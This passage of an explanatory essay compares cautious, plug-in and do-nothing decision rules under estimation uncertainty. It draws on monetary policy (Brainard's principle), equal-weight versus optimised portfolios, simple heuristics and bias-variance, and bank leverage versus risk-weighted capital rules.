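| True effect | Estimate | Plug-in action | Plug-in loss | Loss from doing nothing | Cautious action | Cautious loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 81 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −10 | 121 | 1 | −0.099 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The cautious rule does worse than the plug-in rule when the estimate is right, as in the third row, but only slightly worse when the effect is large compared with the noise. When the true effect is 1, the plug-in action is worse than doing nothing 31% of the time, compared with 16% for the cautious action. The statistician Mark Berliner showed in 1983 that, with one target, the cautious rule's expected loss is never higher than that of doing nothing, whatever the true effect.

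### Brainard's principle

The cautious formula goes back to work by Fisher in 1962, but the economist William Brainard made it famous in 1967. Barlevy explains the reasoning in *Policymaking under uncertainty*. Uncertainty about other influences on the outcome adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the policymaker does, so it gives her no reason to change her action. But a larger action magnifies uncertainty about the effect of policy, so she should accept missing the target on average in return for a less variable outcome.

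Central bankers took this advice seriously. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that Brainard's result was "never far from my mind" in that job and that "a little stodginess" suits a central bank. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, sees the same logic in Fed policy in the late 1990s, when unemployment was unusually low and many officials expected the economy to grow faster than it could sustain. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, repeatedly persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising rates. They raised rates only once while inflation fell below 2%.

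Brainard's policymaker can put probabilities on the effect of policy. Barlevy also considers a policymaker who knows only a range for the effect and minimises the worst-case loss, as in robust control. If every effect in the range is positive, she should act as though the midpoint were the true effect. When the range is centred on the estimate, she therefore takes the plug-in action with no damping. If the range includes both positive and negative effects, she should do nothing.

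The switch between the two is abrupt. If the target is 1 and the effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 2, the best action is 0.995 and the worst loss is 0.98. If the lower bound is −0.01 instead, the best action is zero and the worst loss is 1. When the true effect is 1, this change in the bound raises the actual loss from almost zero to 1. Brainard's damping, by contrast, increases smoothly as the estimate becomes less certain.

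### When doing nothing has the best guarantee

Most earlier theory about how well these rules perform covered a single target. Policymakers usually have several, and even one variable becomes several targets if they care about its path over time.

Suppose a policymaker wants to raise two outcomes by 1 each and has one instrument, set at level *a*, with effects θ₁ and θ₂. Her loss is (1 − θ₁*a*)² + (1 − θ₂*a*)², so doing nothing gives a loss of 2. If θ₂ = −θ₁, the instrument pushes the outcomes in opposite directions and the loss becomes 2 + 2θ₁²*a*², so any action is worse than doing nothing. She cannot be certain from noisy estimates that θ₂ = −θ₁, so if she ever acts on such estimates, her expected loss in this case is above 2.

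Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a general version. Call an instrument misaligned if, to a first approximation, its benefits on some targets exactly cancel its harms on others. Doing nothing minimises the worst expected loss if the uncertainty set includes effects for which every instrument is misaligned or has no effect. It is the only rule that does so if three further conditions hold:

- There are at least two targets.
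- The uncertainty set includes all sufficiently small effects.
- Every possible estimate could arise under every possible effect, with a likelihood that varies continuously with the effect.

The second condition can be much weaker. With one instrument, the uncertainty set need only contain one nonzero misaligned effect. To avoid this result, the policymaker would have to know enough to rule out every effect close to misalignment. Compared with doing nothing, every other rule does worse for at least one possible effect.

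With at least two instruments and two targets, the same three conditions also make doing nothing the unique choice under minimax regret. Minimax regret might seem to avoid this result, because when one instrument is misaligned, nothing would have done better than inaction, so inaction causes no regret. Suppose, however, that the first instrument moves the two outcomes by 1 and −1, and the second moves them by 1.01 and −0.99. Setting the first to −100 and the second to 100 raises both outcomes by 1, and the loss is zero. If the second instrument's effects are really 0.99 and −1.01, the same settings lower both outcomes by 1, and the loss is 8.

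A policymaker who knew the effects could reach zero loss in either case, so doing nothing has a regret of 2 in both. The data barely distinguish the two cases, and become useless for doing so as the difference between the instruments shrinks. Any fixed pair of settings has an average loss of at least 2 across the two cases. Savage's complaint that minimax loss can make a person ignore all evidence therefore also applies to minimax regret here.

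### How much the cautious rule can lose

Montiel Olea and colleagues still reject doing nothing, because its loss stays the same however strong the evidence becomes. The cautious rule's expected loss approaches the best achievable level as the noise shrinks, provided that no instrument merely duplicates the others. Even in the worst case, the cautious rule does only a little worse than doing nothing. The table shows its maximum expected loss as a multiple of the loss from doing nothing.

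| Instruments | Assumptions about the estimates | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | Unbiased, with known variances and correlations | 1.457 |
| One | Also symmetric errors | 1.169 |
| One | Also normal errors, with at least two targets | 1.104 |
| Two | Unbiased, with known variances and correlations | 1.866 |

The limits of 1.457, 1.169 and 1.866 are proven, but the limit of 1.104, or 10.4% above the minimax value, comes from reducing the problem to six variables and searching numerically from a million starting points. If the errors are also independent and equally large, the worst excess is 8.7% with two targets and shrinks as targets are added.

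The plug-in rule's expected loss has no comparable limit. It is infinite when there are as many targets as instruments, or one more. With more targets, it is finite, but errors that are strongly correlated across targets can make it arbitrarily large, even when the total amount of noise is tiny.

The guarantee weakens as instruments are added. For *k* instruments the proved limit is (1 + √(1 + *k*))²/4, or about 4.7 when *k* = 10, although the true worst case may be lower. Berliner found that with one target and five or more instruments, the plug-in rule has lower expected loss than the damping formula.

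These are also limits on expected loss, so a single decision can turn out worse. With one target and one instrument, the loss is at most 2.6 times that of doing nothing when the estimate is two standard errors from the truth, and at most 6.6 times when it is four standard errors away. The plug-in loss has no upper limit, even when the estimate is off by only one standard error.

### An application to interest rates

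Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the rules to US monetary policy, following a 2023 study by Barnichon and Mesters. The 40 targets are inflation and unemployment in each of 20 quarters, and the instrument is a one-off change in the Fed's policy rate. They calculated the recommended change for 90 dates between 1980 and 2022, using the Fed's forecasts at each date and one set of estimated effects. The change recommended by the cautious rule is about 71% of the change recommended by the plug-in rule.

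Nobody knows the true effects, so this comparison cannot show which rule performs better. The study therefore treated a statistical model fitted to US data as the truth, generated 10,000 artificial histories from it, and re-estimated the effects from each. The cautious rule had the smaller loss in only 49.8% of the histories, and the median difference was essentially zero. But its average loss was lower by 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing. That difference equals the loss from having inflation or unemployment 0.47 percentage points off target for five years.

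Nearly all the advantage comes from rare samples in which the estimated effects are small and the plug-in rule produces a very large change. In the worst 1% of cases, the plug-in rule's extra loss can be several times the loss from doing nothing. A central bank that compared the two rules over a few decades of its own decisions could easily find no difference between them.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) found a larger advantage when the policymaker chooses a whole path of interest rates. It compared the plug-in rule with one that minimises expected loss given the remaining uncertainty about the effects. The second rule had the lower expected loss for 95.1% to 99.9% of the plausible effects tried, and its recommendations were steadier. For the start of 2006, it recommended raising rates and then partly reversing the rise, whether the bank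 surprised the public each quarter or announced its path in advance. The plug-in path changed shape and direction between the two cases.

### Why bias matters more than noise

Policymakers can often choose between an estimate that is right on average but noisy and one that is more precise but slightly biased. Statisticians usually rank estimates by mean squared error, which gives equal weight to variance and squared bias. Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that a policymaker who worries about the worst case should give bias much more weight.

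They argue that, for all three rules, the expected loss depends only on the size of the effects relative to the noise. If the noise doubles, the worst case moves to effects twice as large, and the worst expected loss stays the same. This holds only if the uncertainty set has no upper limit on the size of the effects. A policymaker who is confident that the effect is about 1 still has good reason to want a more precise estimate.

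Bias can hide the direction of the effect. In the case of one target and one instrument, suppose the estimate may be biased by up to some small amount in either direction. A true effect of 0.01 with a bias of −0.01 produces the same data as a true effect of −0.01 with a bias of 0.01. An action that helps in one case hurts in the other, and its average loss over the two is higher than the loss from doing nothing. If any bias is possible, however small, doing nothing is the only choice under both minimax loss and minimax regret, provided the uncertainty set includes all small effects.

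More data can make a biased estimate more harmful. Suppose the true effect is 0.1, the estimate is −0.1 and the target is 1. With a standard error of 0.1, the cautious action is −5 and the loss is 2.25. With a standard error of 0.01, the rule barely reduces its response to the wrong estimate, so the action is −9.9 and the loss is 3.96. The cautious rule protects against estimation error but makes no allowance for misspecification.

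For the effects of monetary policy, this favours local projections, which estimate the effect at each future date with a separate regression. The usual alternative is a vector autoregression, a single model of how all the variables evolve together. Vector autoregressions give more precise estimates but can be biased if they include too few past values. Plagborg-Møller, Wolf and a colleague found in 2024 that vector autoregressions tend to have the lower mean squared error. The two recommendations are compatible because they serve different purposes, and a policymaker who cares mainly about average performance may still prefer a vector autoregression.

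### Squared losses, known noise and a safe status quo

The plug-in rule's expected loss is infinite only if the loss is unbounded and the policymaker can take extreme actions. Even then, the infinity can be irrelevant in practice. When the true effect is ten standard errors from zero, the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign is less than one in a billion trillion.

The finding that damping makes harmful actions less frequent is more robust. With one instrument, it holds for any loss that increases as the action moves away from its best value in either direction. But the right amount of damping depends on the loss. The cautious action falls short of the target on average, by the policymaker's estimate, so it is a poor choice if undershooting does far more harm than overshooting. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe squared loss as a convenient benchmark that other losses could replace,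 but their evidence against the plug-in rule also relies on squared loss.

The cautious rule also depends on an accurate standard error, because underestimating the noise moves it back towards the plug-in rule. In the first row of the earlier table, a policymaker who believed the standard error was 0.1 when it was really 1 would take an action of 5 and have a loss of 16, compared with 0.81 for the correctly damped action.

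Another assumption is that errors in the estimated effects are unrelated to other surprises. Brainard noted that a connection between the two can justify a stronger response. If policy tends to be most powerful when unexpected shocks make it most needed, a larger action helps offset the shocks.

The case for doing nothing assumes that the status quo is available and that its consequences do not depend on the unknown effects. Withholding the model meets both conditions in the release example. For an AI system already in use, "doing nothing" could mean leaving it running, which might be the option with the least certain consequences. Brainard's reasoning favours the setting whose effects the policymaker understands best, which is not always the current one.

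Waiting can also make later action harder. The cautious rule's multiplier depends only on the estimate and its standard error, so the rule reduces the plug-in action by the same proportion in a crisis as in calm times. In late 2008 the Fed instead cut its rate quickly to almost zero. Jefferson says officials had an extra reason to act forcefully because they knew the floor on interest rates might soon limit their options. He adds that uncertainty about how long inflation will persist also tends to call for a stronger response, whether or not policymakers assign probabilities.

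Caution can also be self-defeating when other people anticipate it. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) adds the public's expectations of inflation to Brainard's model. Suppose a one-point cut in the interest rate raises inflation by one point on average, with a variance of 0.5, and a shock lowers inflation by one point. If the shock is a surprise, a cautious central bank cuts by two thirds of a point and expects inflation to be a third of a point below target. If the public sees the shock coming, it expects the bank to tolerate low inflation, which pushes inflation down further. The bank then cuts by the full point and expects inflation to be half a point below target. If it had ignored its uncertainty from the start, it would have made the same cut and expected to hit the target.

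The problem arises when a bank decides anew each time and takes expectations as given. Dupraz and colleagues show that a bank able to commit in advance would respond fully to foreseen shocks and reduce its response only to surprises. Montiel Olea and colleagues assume commitment, and their estimated effects include the public's reaction to a policy change. But their application treats each date as a one-off decision, so it does not test how the cautious rule would perform once the public had learned to expect it.

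## Equal weights against optimised weights

Brainard's policymaker had one uncertain effect to estimate, whereas an investor choosing among 25 assets has 350 quantities to estimate: 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to use these numbers to find the best possible portfolio. A much older rule, called 1/N by economists, uses none of them and puts an equal share of wealth into each of the *N* assets. In about the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

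### How optimisation magnifies a small error

Markowitz's investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, so she chooses the portfolio that maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance,

where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. To find this mean-variance portfolio, she multiplies the list of expected returns by the inverse of the covariance matrix and divides by γ. The standard version is a plug-in rule based on past returns.

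DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, show how badly a small estimation error can distort optimised weights. In their example, two assets each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula puts 635% of her wealth into it and −535% into the second. A negative share means selling the asset short, that is, borrowing it and selling it.

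The weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. The weights must add up to 100%, so the investor divides both numbers by their sum, which is only 0.17. The resulting portfolio still has a true expected return of 8%, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%. With ten years of data, chance alone would make the two estimated returns differ by at least one percentage point about a quarter of the time.

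### Fourteen models against 1/N

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version of the study, compared 1/N with 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets of monthly returns. The datasets covered US sectors and industries, national stock indexes, and portfolios of US shares sorted by company size and value. Each month the researchers estimated each model's inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, formed its portfolio and recorded the return in the following month.

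The comparison used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free return the investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. Turnover is the share of wealth traded each month.

The plug-in rule was one of the 14 models. Others pulled the estimated returns towards a common value, ignored expected returns and minimised variance, banned short sales, or blended two portfolios. None was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for three of the datasets.

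| Dataset | Best portfolio in hindsight | 1/N | Plug-in rule on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| National stock indexes | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
| Size and value portfolios with four factors | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

The first column shows that an investor who knew the inputs could have gained a lot by optimising. On the national indexes, the plug-in rule's weight on the world index ranged from −80,009% to +256,461%. The optimising models did relatively well on a dataset with only three assets, where they had nine quantities to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark that any more elaborate rule should beat, not as a recommendation to investors.

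### How much data optimisation needs

The draft also derives when the plug-in rule should start to win. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns from *M* months of data, 1/N has the lower expected loss when

*N*/*M* > *S*² − *s*²,

where *S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the true best portfolio and *s* is that of 1/N. The left side is the cost of estimation error, which rises with the number of assets and falls with the amount of data. The right side is the cost of not optimising.

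Suppose *S* is 0.15 and *s* is 0.12. With 25 assets, the plug-in rule needs more than 25/0.0081, or about 3,090, months of data. With 50 assets it needs twice as many. These figures are close to the study's estimates of about 3,000 and 6,000 months, calibrated to the US stock market. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Even if someone had 250 years of returns, the early ones would come from a different economy.

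The estimates depend heavily on how much better the best portfolio is. If *S* were 0.40, the same formula would give 172 months for 25 assets. The result therefore applies to markets where the gain from optimising is small and hard to measure, and can't be used as a general estimate of how much data an optimised rule needs.

### Replications and exceptions

In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no rule beat 1/N on every dataset and measure. But with a 120-month window, the 12 alternatives from the original study had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 cases originally. At the 10% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about seven such results.

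Gelmini and Uberti attribute the extra wins to higher market volatility in recent decades. The number of significant wins also rose with more data, from 8 with a 60-month window to 19 with 120 months and 24 when the window kept growing. On the industry dataset, the plug-in rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 with the 120-month window and traded 154 times the investor's wealth each month. With the growing window, its Sharpe ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.22 for 1/N.

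Other researchers have argued that the original comparison was unfair to optimisation. Kritzman, Page and Turkington reported in 2010 that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when investors estimate expected returns from long samples. In 2012 Kirby and Ostdiek attributed optimisation's poor results to the choice of portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They proposed rules that adjust each asset's share mainly according to its recent volatility, and these beat equal weights even after high trading costs.

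Volatility is much easier to estimate than expected return, so it makes sense to use volatility and ignore expected return. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for leaving out correlations too. In the 2024 replication, the rule that most often had the highest Sharpe ratio with the 120-month window was one that gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's risk instead of an equal share of the money.

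Some reported wins over 1/N may reflect the choice of data. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification*, tested 13 rules that their inventors had shown to beat 1/N. All 13 beat it on a standard dataset of 25 portfolios. Li then built 6,000 datasets from randomly chosen US stocks, and no rule beat 1/N significantly in more than 10% of them. Most rules did significantly worse than 1/N on average. A rule that used the assets' past returns, volatilities and correlations to switch between optimised and equal weights did better than either.

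### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain these results by splitting a model's expected squared error on a new case into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Irreducible error is noise that no model can predict. Bias is a model's tendency to predict too high or too low on average. Variance is how much its predictions would change if the analyst fitted it to a different sample. A more complex model usually has less bias, because it can fit real patterns more closely, but more variance, because it also fits accidental ones. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) gives the example of predicting how long a car will last. Adding the driver's weight to a model that already includes the car's make and design would probably make its predictions worse.

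The same arithmetic applies to portfolio weights. Suppose an investor wants the lowest variance from two assets, and the best share for the first is 60%. A wrong share adds to the variance in proportion to its squared distance from 60%. An equal split is off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. Suppose an estimate from ten years of data is right on average but has a standard error of 0.2. Its expected squared error is 0.04, four times as large, so it would need forty years of data to match the equal split.

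A blend of the two does better still. If the investor gives the fixed share a weight of 80% and the estimate 20%, the expected squared error is 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008. The table shows the results for other values of the best share.

| Best share | Always 50% | Estimated share | Blend of 80% fixed and 20% estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
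| 70% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 90% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.104 |

The fixed share does better only if it is close to the best share. The estimate's expected error is the same in every row, so the rule that needs more data has the better worst case here.

### Equal weights and single cues in prediction

Psychologists had found something similar decades earlier. In 1979 Robyn Dawes reviewed tests of what he called improper linear models. In the simplest, the researcher chooses the relevant variables, puts them on a common scale, decides whether each counts for or against the outcome, and adds them up with equal weights. Dawes compared this with human judges and with regression, which estimates the weights from past cases. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, with regression tested on cases not used to estimate its weights.

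| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression clearly outperformed equal weights when it was fitted to hundreds of cases, but did worse in the two smaller samples. The equal-weight model also relied on human knowledge to choose the variables and the sign of each weight.

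Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested an even more frugal rule, "take-the-best". To judge which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, a person using this rule looks first at the cue that has most often pointed to the right answer, such as attendance. If the schools differ on that cue, she decides on it alone; otherwise she moves to the next cue. The rule never combines cues, but it needs past cases to rank them.

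*Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* describes the main comparison, which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published in 1999. The comparison covered 20 environments, from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. The researchers fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases | Average number of cues used |
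|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
| Regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression fitted the known cases best and predicted the new ones worst, as expected from the bias-variance argument, but the margins are small. The researchers had also reduced every cue to a yes-or-no value, which discarded detail that regression could have used. Bank regulators have similarly compared simple and complex indicators of bank failure.

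### Simple rules as very strong priors

Gigerenzer and his colleagues concluded that ignoring information can improve decisions. Parpart, Jones and Love disputed this in 2018. They proved that equal weighting and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior belief and revises it as data arrive. An infinitely strong prior, which no data can move, produces the simple rule, while a very weak prior produces ordinary regression. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength always predicted better than either extreme. They concluded that simple rules do well because the assumptions built into them are roughly right, and that it is better to give data less weight than to discard them.

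The two-asset example shows how this works. Suppose the investor's prior for the best share is a normal distribution centred on 50%, with standard deviation τ. After seeing an estimate with a standard error of 0.2, she should give the fixed 50% a weight of

0.04/(0.04 + τ²)

and the estimate the rest. When τ is 0.1 the weight is 80%, which is the blend in the earlier table. As τ shrinks to zero she ends up with equal weights, and as it grows she ends up with the plug-in rule. The cautious rule for monetary policy also scales back a noisy estimate, although it pulls the decision towards doing nothing.

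An intermediate rule helps only if the prior is about the right strength. The 80% blend does much worse than the plain estimate when the best share is 90%. In the 2006 draft, one Bayesian model moved the estimated returns 31% to 66% of the way towards a common value, depending on the dataset. That was too little, and the model did only slightly better than the plug-in rule.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combine forecasts of the US stock market's return from 13 predictors. They estimate optimised weights on one period, then use a later period to choose how far to move them towards equality. Equal weights give the lowest error variance when every row of the forecasts' error covariance matrix has the same sum, which means that each forecast is equally redundant with the group as a whole.

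For forecasts one month ahead, the method moved almost all the way to equal weights. It beat a simple historical average in every split of the data, including those where neither equal nor optimised weights did. At horizons of one and two years, versions of the optimised weights did best. The gains shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to 2024. This is evidence for intermediate rules, but only over short horizons and with enough past outcomes to tune them.

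### How badly equal weights can do

All of these comparisons measure average performance. A rule that is right 71% of the time on average can be wrong every time in a particular environment. Take-the-best, for example, gets every answer wrong if its first cue always differs between the two options and always points to the wrong one.

The 1/N rule caps the investor's loss at 100% of her wealth, but under the plug-in rule she can lose more. In the example with two nearly identical assets, she would lose 117% of her wealth if the first fell by 10% and the second rose by 10%. However, the cap comes from not borrowing or selling short, rather than from equal weighting, so any optimised portfolio with the same restrictions has it too.

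The regret of 1/N has no such cap unless the uncertainty set limits how good the best portfolio can be. Li shows that the loss from using 1/N instead of the true best portfolio is at least (*S*² − *s*²)/(2γ). With γ equal to 1 and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the best portfolio and 0.12 for 1/N, this minimum is equivalent to losing about 0.4% a month. If every expected return doubles and the risks stay the same, both Sharpe ratios double and the minimum loss quadruples.

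An investor who reasons from the worst case may not choose equal weights. DeMiguel and colleagues describe a model in which an investor guards against errors in her estimates. As her aversion to uncertainty grows without limit, her portfolio approaches the minimum-variance portfolio, which still relies on estimated covariances.

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal reached a different answer in 2012 with an uncertainty set containing all return distributions within a certain distance of the estimated one. Their penalty for uncertainty grows with the size of the weights. The sum of squared weights is 0.5 for an equal split of two assets and 69 for the portfolio of 635% and −535%. As the set widens, this penalty outweighs everything else and the best portfolio approaches 1/N. Equal weighting can thus be a bounded-error rule, but the bound comes from a stated uncertainty set and a proof, which performance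 comparisons between portfolios don't provide.

### The dispute over unknown unknowns

Investors at least have past returns to go on, whereas Thorstad and Mogensen consider people who care about the very long-run effects of their actions but don't know what those effects are or how likely they are. They call these people clueless. Even getting up early might slightly change the course of history, for better or worse. If a person assigned getting up early a one in 10¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and sleeping late a one in 10¹⁴ chance, she would maximise expected value by staying in bed, even though nobody can tell such tiny probabilities apart.

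In their view, using a whole set of probabilities does not help much. Almost any action is permissible if it only has to be best under one probability in the set, and almost none is if it has to be best under all of them. A rule based on the highest and lowest expected values depends entirely on extreme scenarios.

Thorstad and Mogensen ask how a person should decide, rather than which action is best. They defend heuristics, meaning procedures that use only part of the available information and process it simply. One reason is that careful analysis takes time and effort that small decisions don't justify. The other is the bias-variance argument. A model of the distant future needs many variables and assumptions, most of them poorly supported, so its variance could easily add more error than its lower bias removes.

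The case for simple models is weaker for important decisions. Someone deciding when to get up should use a simple model of the short-term consequences, but someone giving away a billion dollars should gather evidence and build detailed models that include long-term effects. Releasing a powerful AI system is much closer to the second case.

In the forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, Anthony DiGiovanni says that the bias-variance argument is irrelevant when the problem is misspecification. He also doubts that a heuristic's success in everyday matters tells us much about its effects over the very long term, or that people's intuitions about which procedures work are reliable at that scale. He presents these points as brief reactions, not a full argument.

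His first point is slightly too strong. The bias term does include errors from a wrong model, and a fixed 50% share is a wrong model that can still have the smaller error. But the calculation assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose the best share moves from 60% to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability, after the investor has collected her data. The average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.10 for the fixed share and from 0.04 to 0.13 for the estimate. Both rise by 0.09, so the fixed share keeps its advantage, but its simplicity gives it no extra protection against the change. If the investor knew that the best share had moved to 90%, the estimate would be better than the fixed share.

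A partial reply is that old data soon become useless in a changing world, which leaves less to estimate from and makes variance a bigger problem. This favours simple rules only because it increases estimation error, and it does not show that they cope with possibilities nobody has thought of. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves note that researchers usually measure bias and variance by comparing predictions with outcomes, and nobody has observed outcomes in the distant future.

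DiGiovanni's own, more radical conclusion, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), is that people cannot compare the overall value of different strategies because they cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter. *A case for ignoring unawareness* replies that people can reasonably prefer simple, robust arguments to complex, fragile ones. But using that rule to choose between arguments requires a separate reason to expect the simpler argument to be right about futures nobody has imagined.

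In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad observes that institutions can do more analysis than individuals, face higher stakes and have not had their habits shaped by evolution. Simple rules that work for individuals may therefore work badly for institutions. He instead recommends methods that planners developed for deep uncertainty, such as those used alongside standard analysis in a project to protect London from flooding until 2100. The planners risked building a barrier too low to protect the city or wasting billions on one that was too high, and climate models could not reliably predict local conditions.

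*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines robust satisficing, a principle from this field. The planner looks for an option that gives acceptable results across a wide range of scenarios. If the planner checks every scenario in the range and the option passes, robust satisficing comes much closer to a bounded-error rule than 1/N or take-the-best does, but it also takes far more modelling.

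## Bank capital set by a leverage limit or by risk models

Bank regulators choose between weighting a bank's assets equally, as a leverage limit does, and weighting them by estimated risk. Banks know which rule applies to them and adjust what they hold, so a rule that would have worked well on past data may stop working once regulators adopt it. By contrast, an investor who splits her money equally does not change how her assets behave.

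### Two measures of the same capital

A bank funds its loans and other assets partly with deposits and other borrowing, and partly with capital, which is money from shareholders plus profits the bank has kept. Losses reduce capital first, and if they exceed it, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Regulators therefore set minimum levels of capital.

The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, which count each asset in proportion to its supposed risk. In 1988 the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, set weights of 100% for business loans, 50% for mortgages and zero for the government bonds of rich countries. Banks needed capital of at least 8% of the weighted total.

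The two ratios can rank the same banks in opposite orders:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds (weight 0%) | 20 | 10 |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | 80 | 0 |
| Business loans (weight 100%) | 0 | 90 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 40 | 90 |
| Capital | 3.5 | 6 |
| Leverage ratio | 3.5% | 6% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 8.75% | 6.7% |

Bank A passes a risk-weighted minimum of 8% but fails a leverage minimum of 4%, and Bank B does the opposite. Which result is right depends on which loans lose value. If mortgages lose 5% of their value, Bank A loses 4 and is insolvent. If business loans lose 7%, Bank B loses 6.3 and is insolvent.

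A bank that meets a 4% leverage limit can absorb any loss of up to 4% of its assets, whatever they are, provided its accounts value them correctly. The limit doesn't ensure that the bank can absorb larger losses, or show how likely they are. Risk weights alone don't set any such minimum, since a bank that held only zero-weighted bonds would need no capital.

In 2004 Basel II went further and let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) estimates that a large bank's models had several million parameters. Banks typically had 20 to 30 years of data for estimating credit risk and less than five for market risk.

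### Which ratio predicted failure

Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, presented the paper at a conference of central bankers. Its title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators, too, would do better with simple rules.

One study compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted capital ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning they were wound up or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', which was significant at the 1% level, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. In a regression that included both ratios, each extra percentage point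 on the leverage ratio was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure, while the risk-weighted ratio was not a significant predictor.

Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among about 8,500 mostly small, regional US banks, 442 of which failed. When each ratio was tested on its own, only the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure. When the regression included both, a higher leverage ratio went with more failures.

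That odd result makes sense because the leverage ratio equals the risk-weighted ratio multiplied by the average risk weight. For Bank A, 8.75% × 40% = 3.5%. If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with a higher average risk weight. Among the US banks, assets with higher weights were in fact riskier. Among the large global banks, those with low-weighted assets were more likely to fail, so the weights were misleading.

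Haldane and Madouros suggested two explanations. Risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. Alternatively, US banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

To choose between these, they tried predicting US bank failures from five standard indicators of a bank's health. They fitted a model with all five indicators to a random sample of banks, tested it on about 4,300 others and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it did better than assuming equal risk but still worse than a single measure of liquid assets.

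This is the trade-off between bias and variance, which was extreme in the smallest samples. Only about 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contained about five failures from which to estimate five effects. The test also compared many indicators with few, so we cannot tell from it why risk weights did better than leverage among US banks.

### When a capital model forgets

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, examined the models themselves. In the version of Basel II they studied, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's chance of default over the next year. This is another plug-in rule, because a formula then converts the estimates into a capital requirement that should cover losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

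The researchers took corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011, cut them into overlapping ten-year blocks and drew blocks at random to create 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. They applied three rules to a typical loan portfolio. The first, Basel I, required capital equal to 8% of business loans. The second, also part of Basel II, required between 1.6% and 12%, depending on the borrower's credit rating. The third used the formula, with default rates averaged over the previous five years, the shortest period allowed. The table shows how often losses exceeded the required capital.

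| Loans | Model | Basel I | Fixed weights by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1.0% of years | 0% | 0% |
| Rated B (risky) | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
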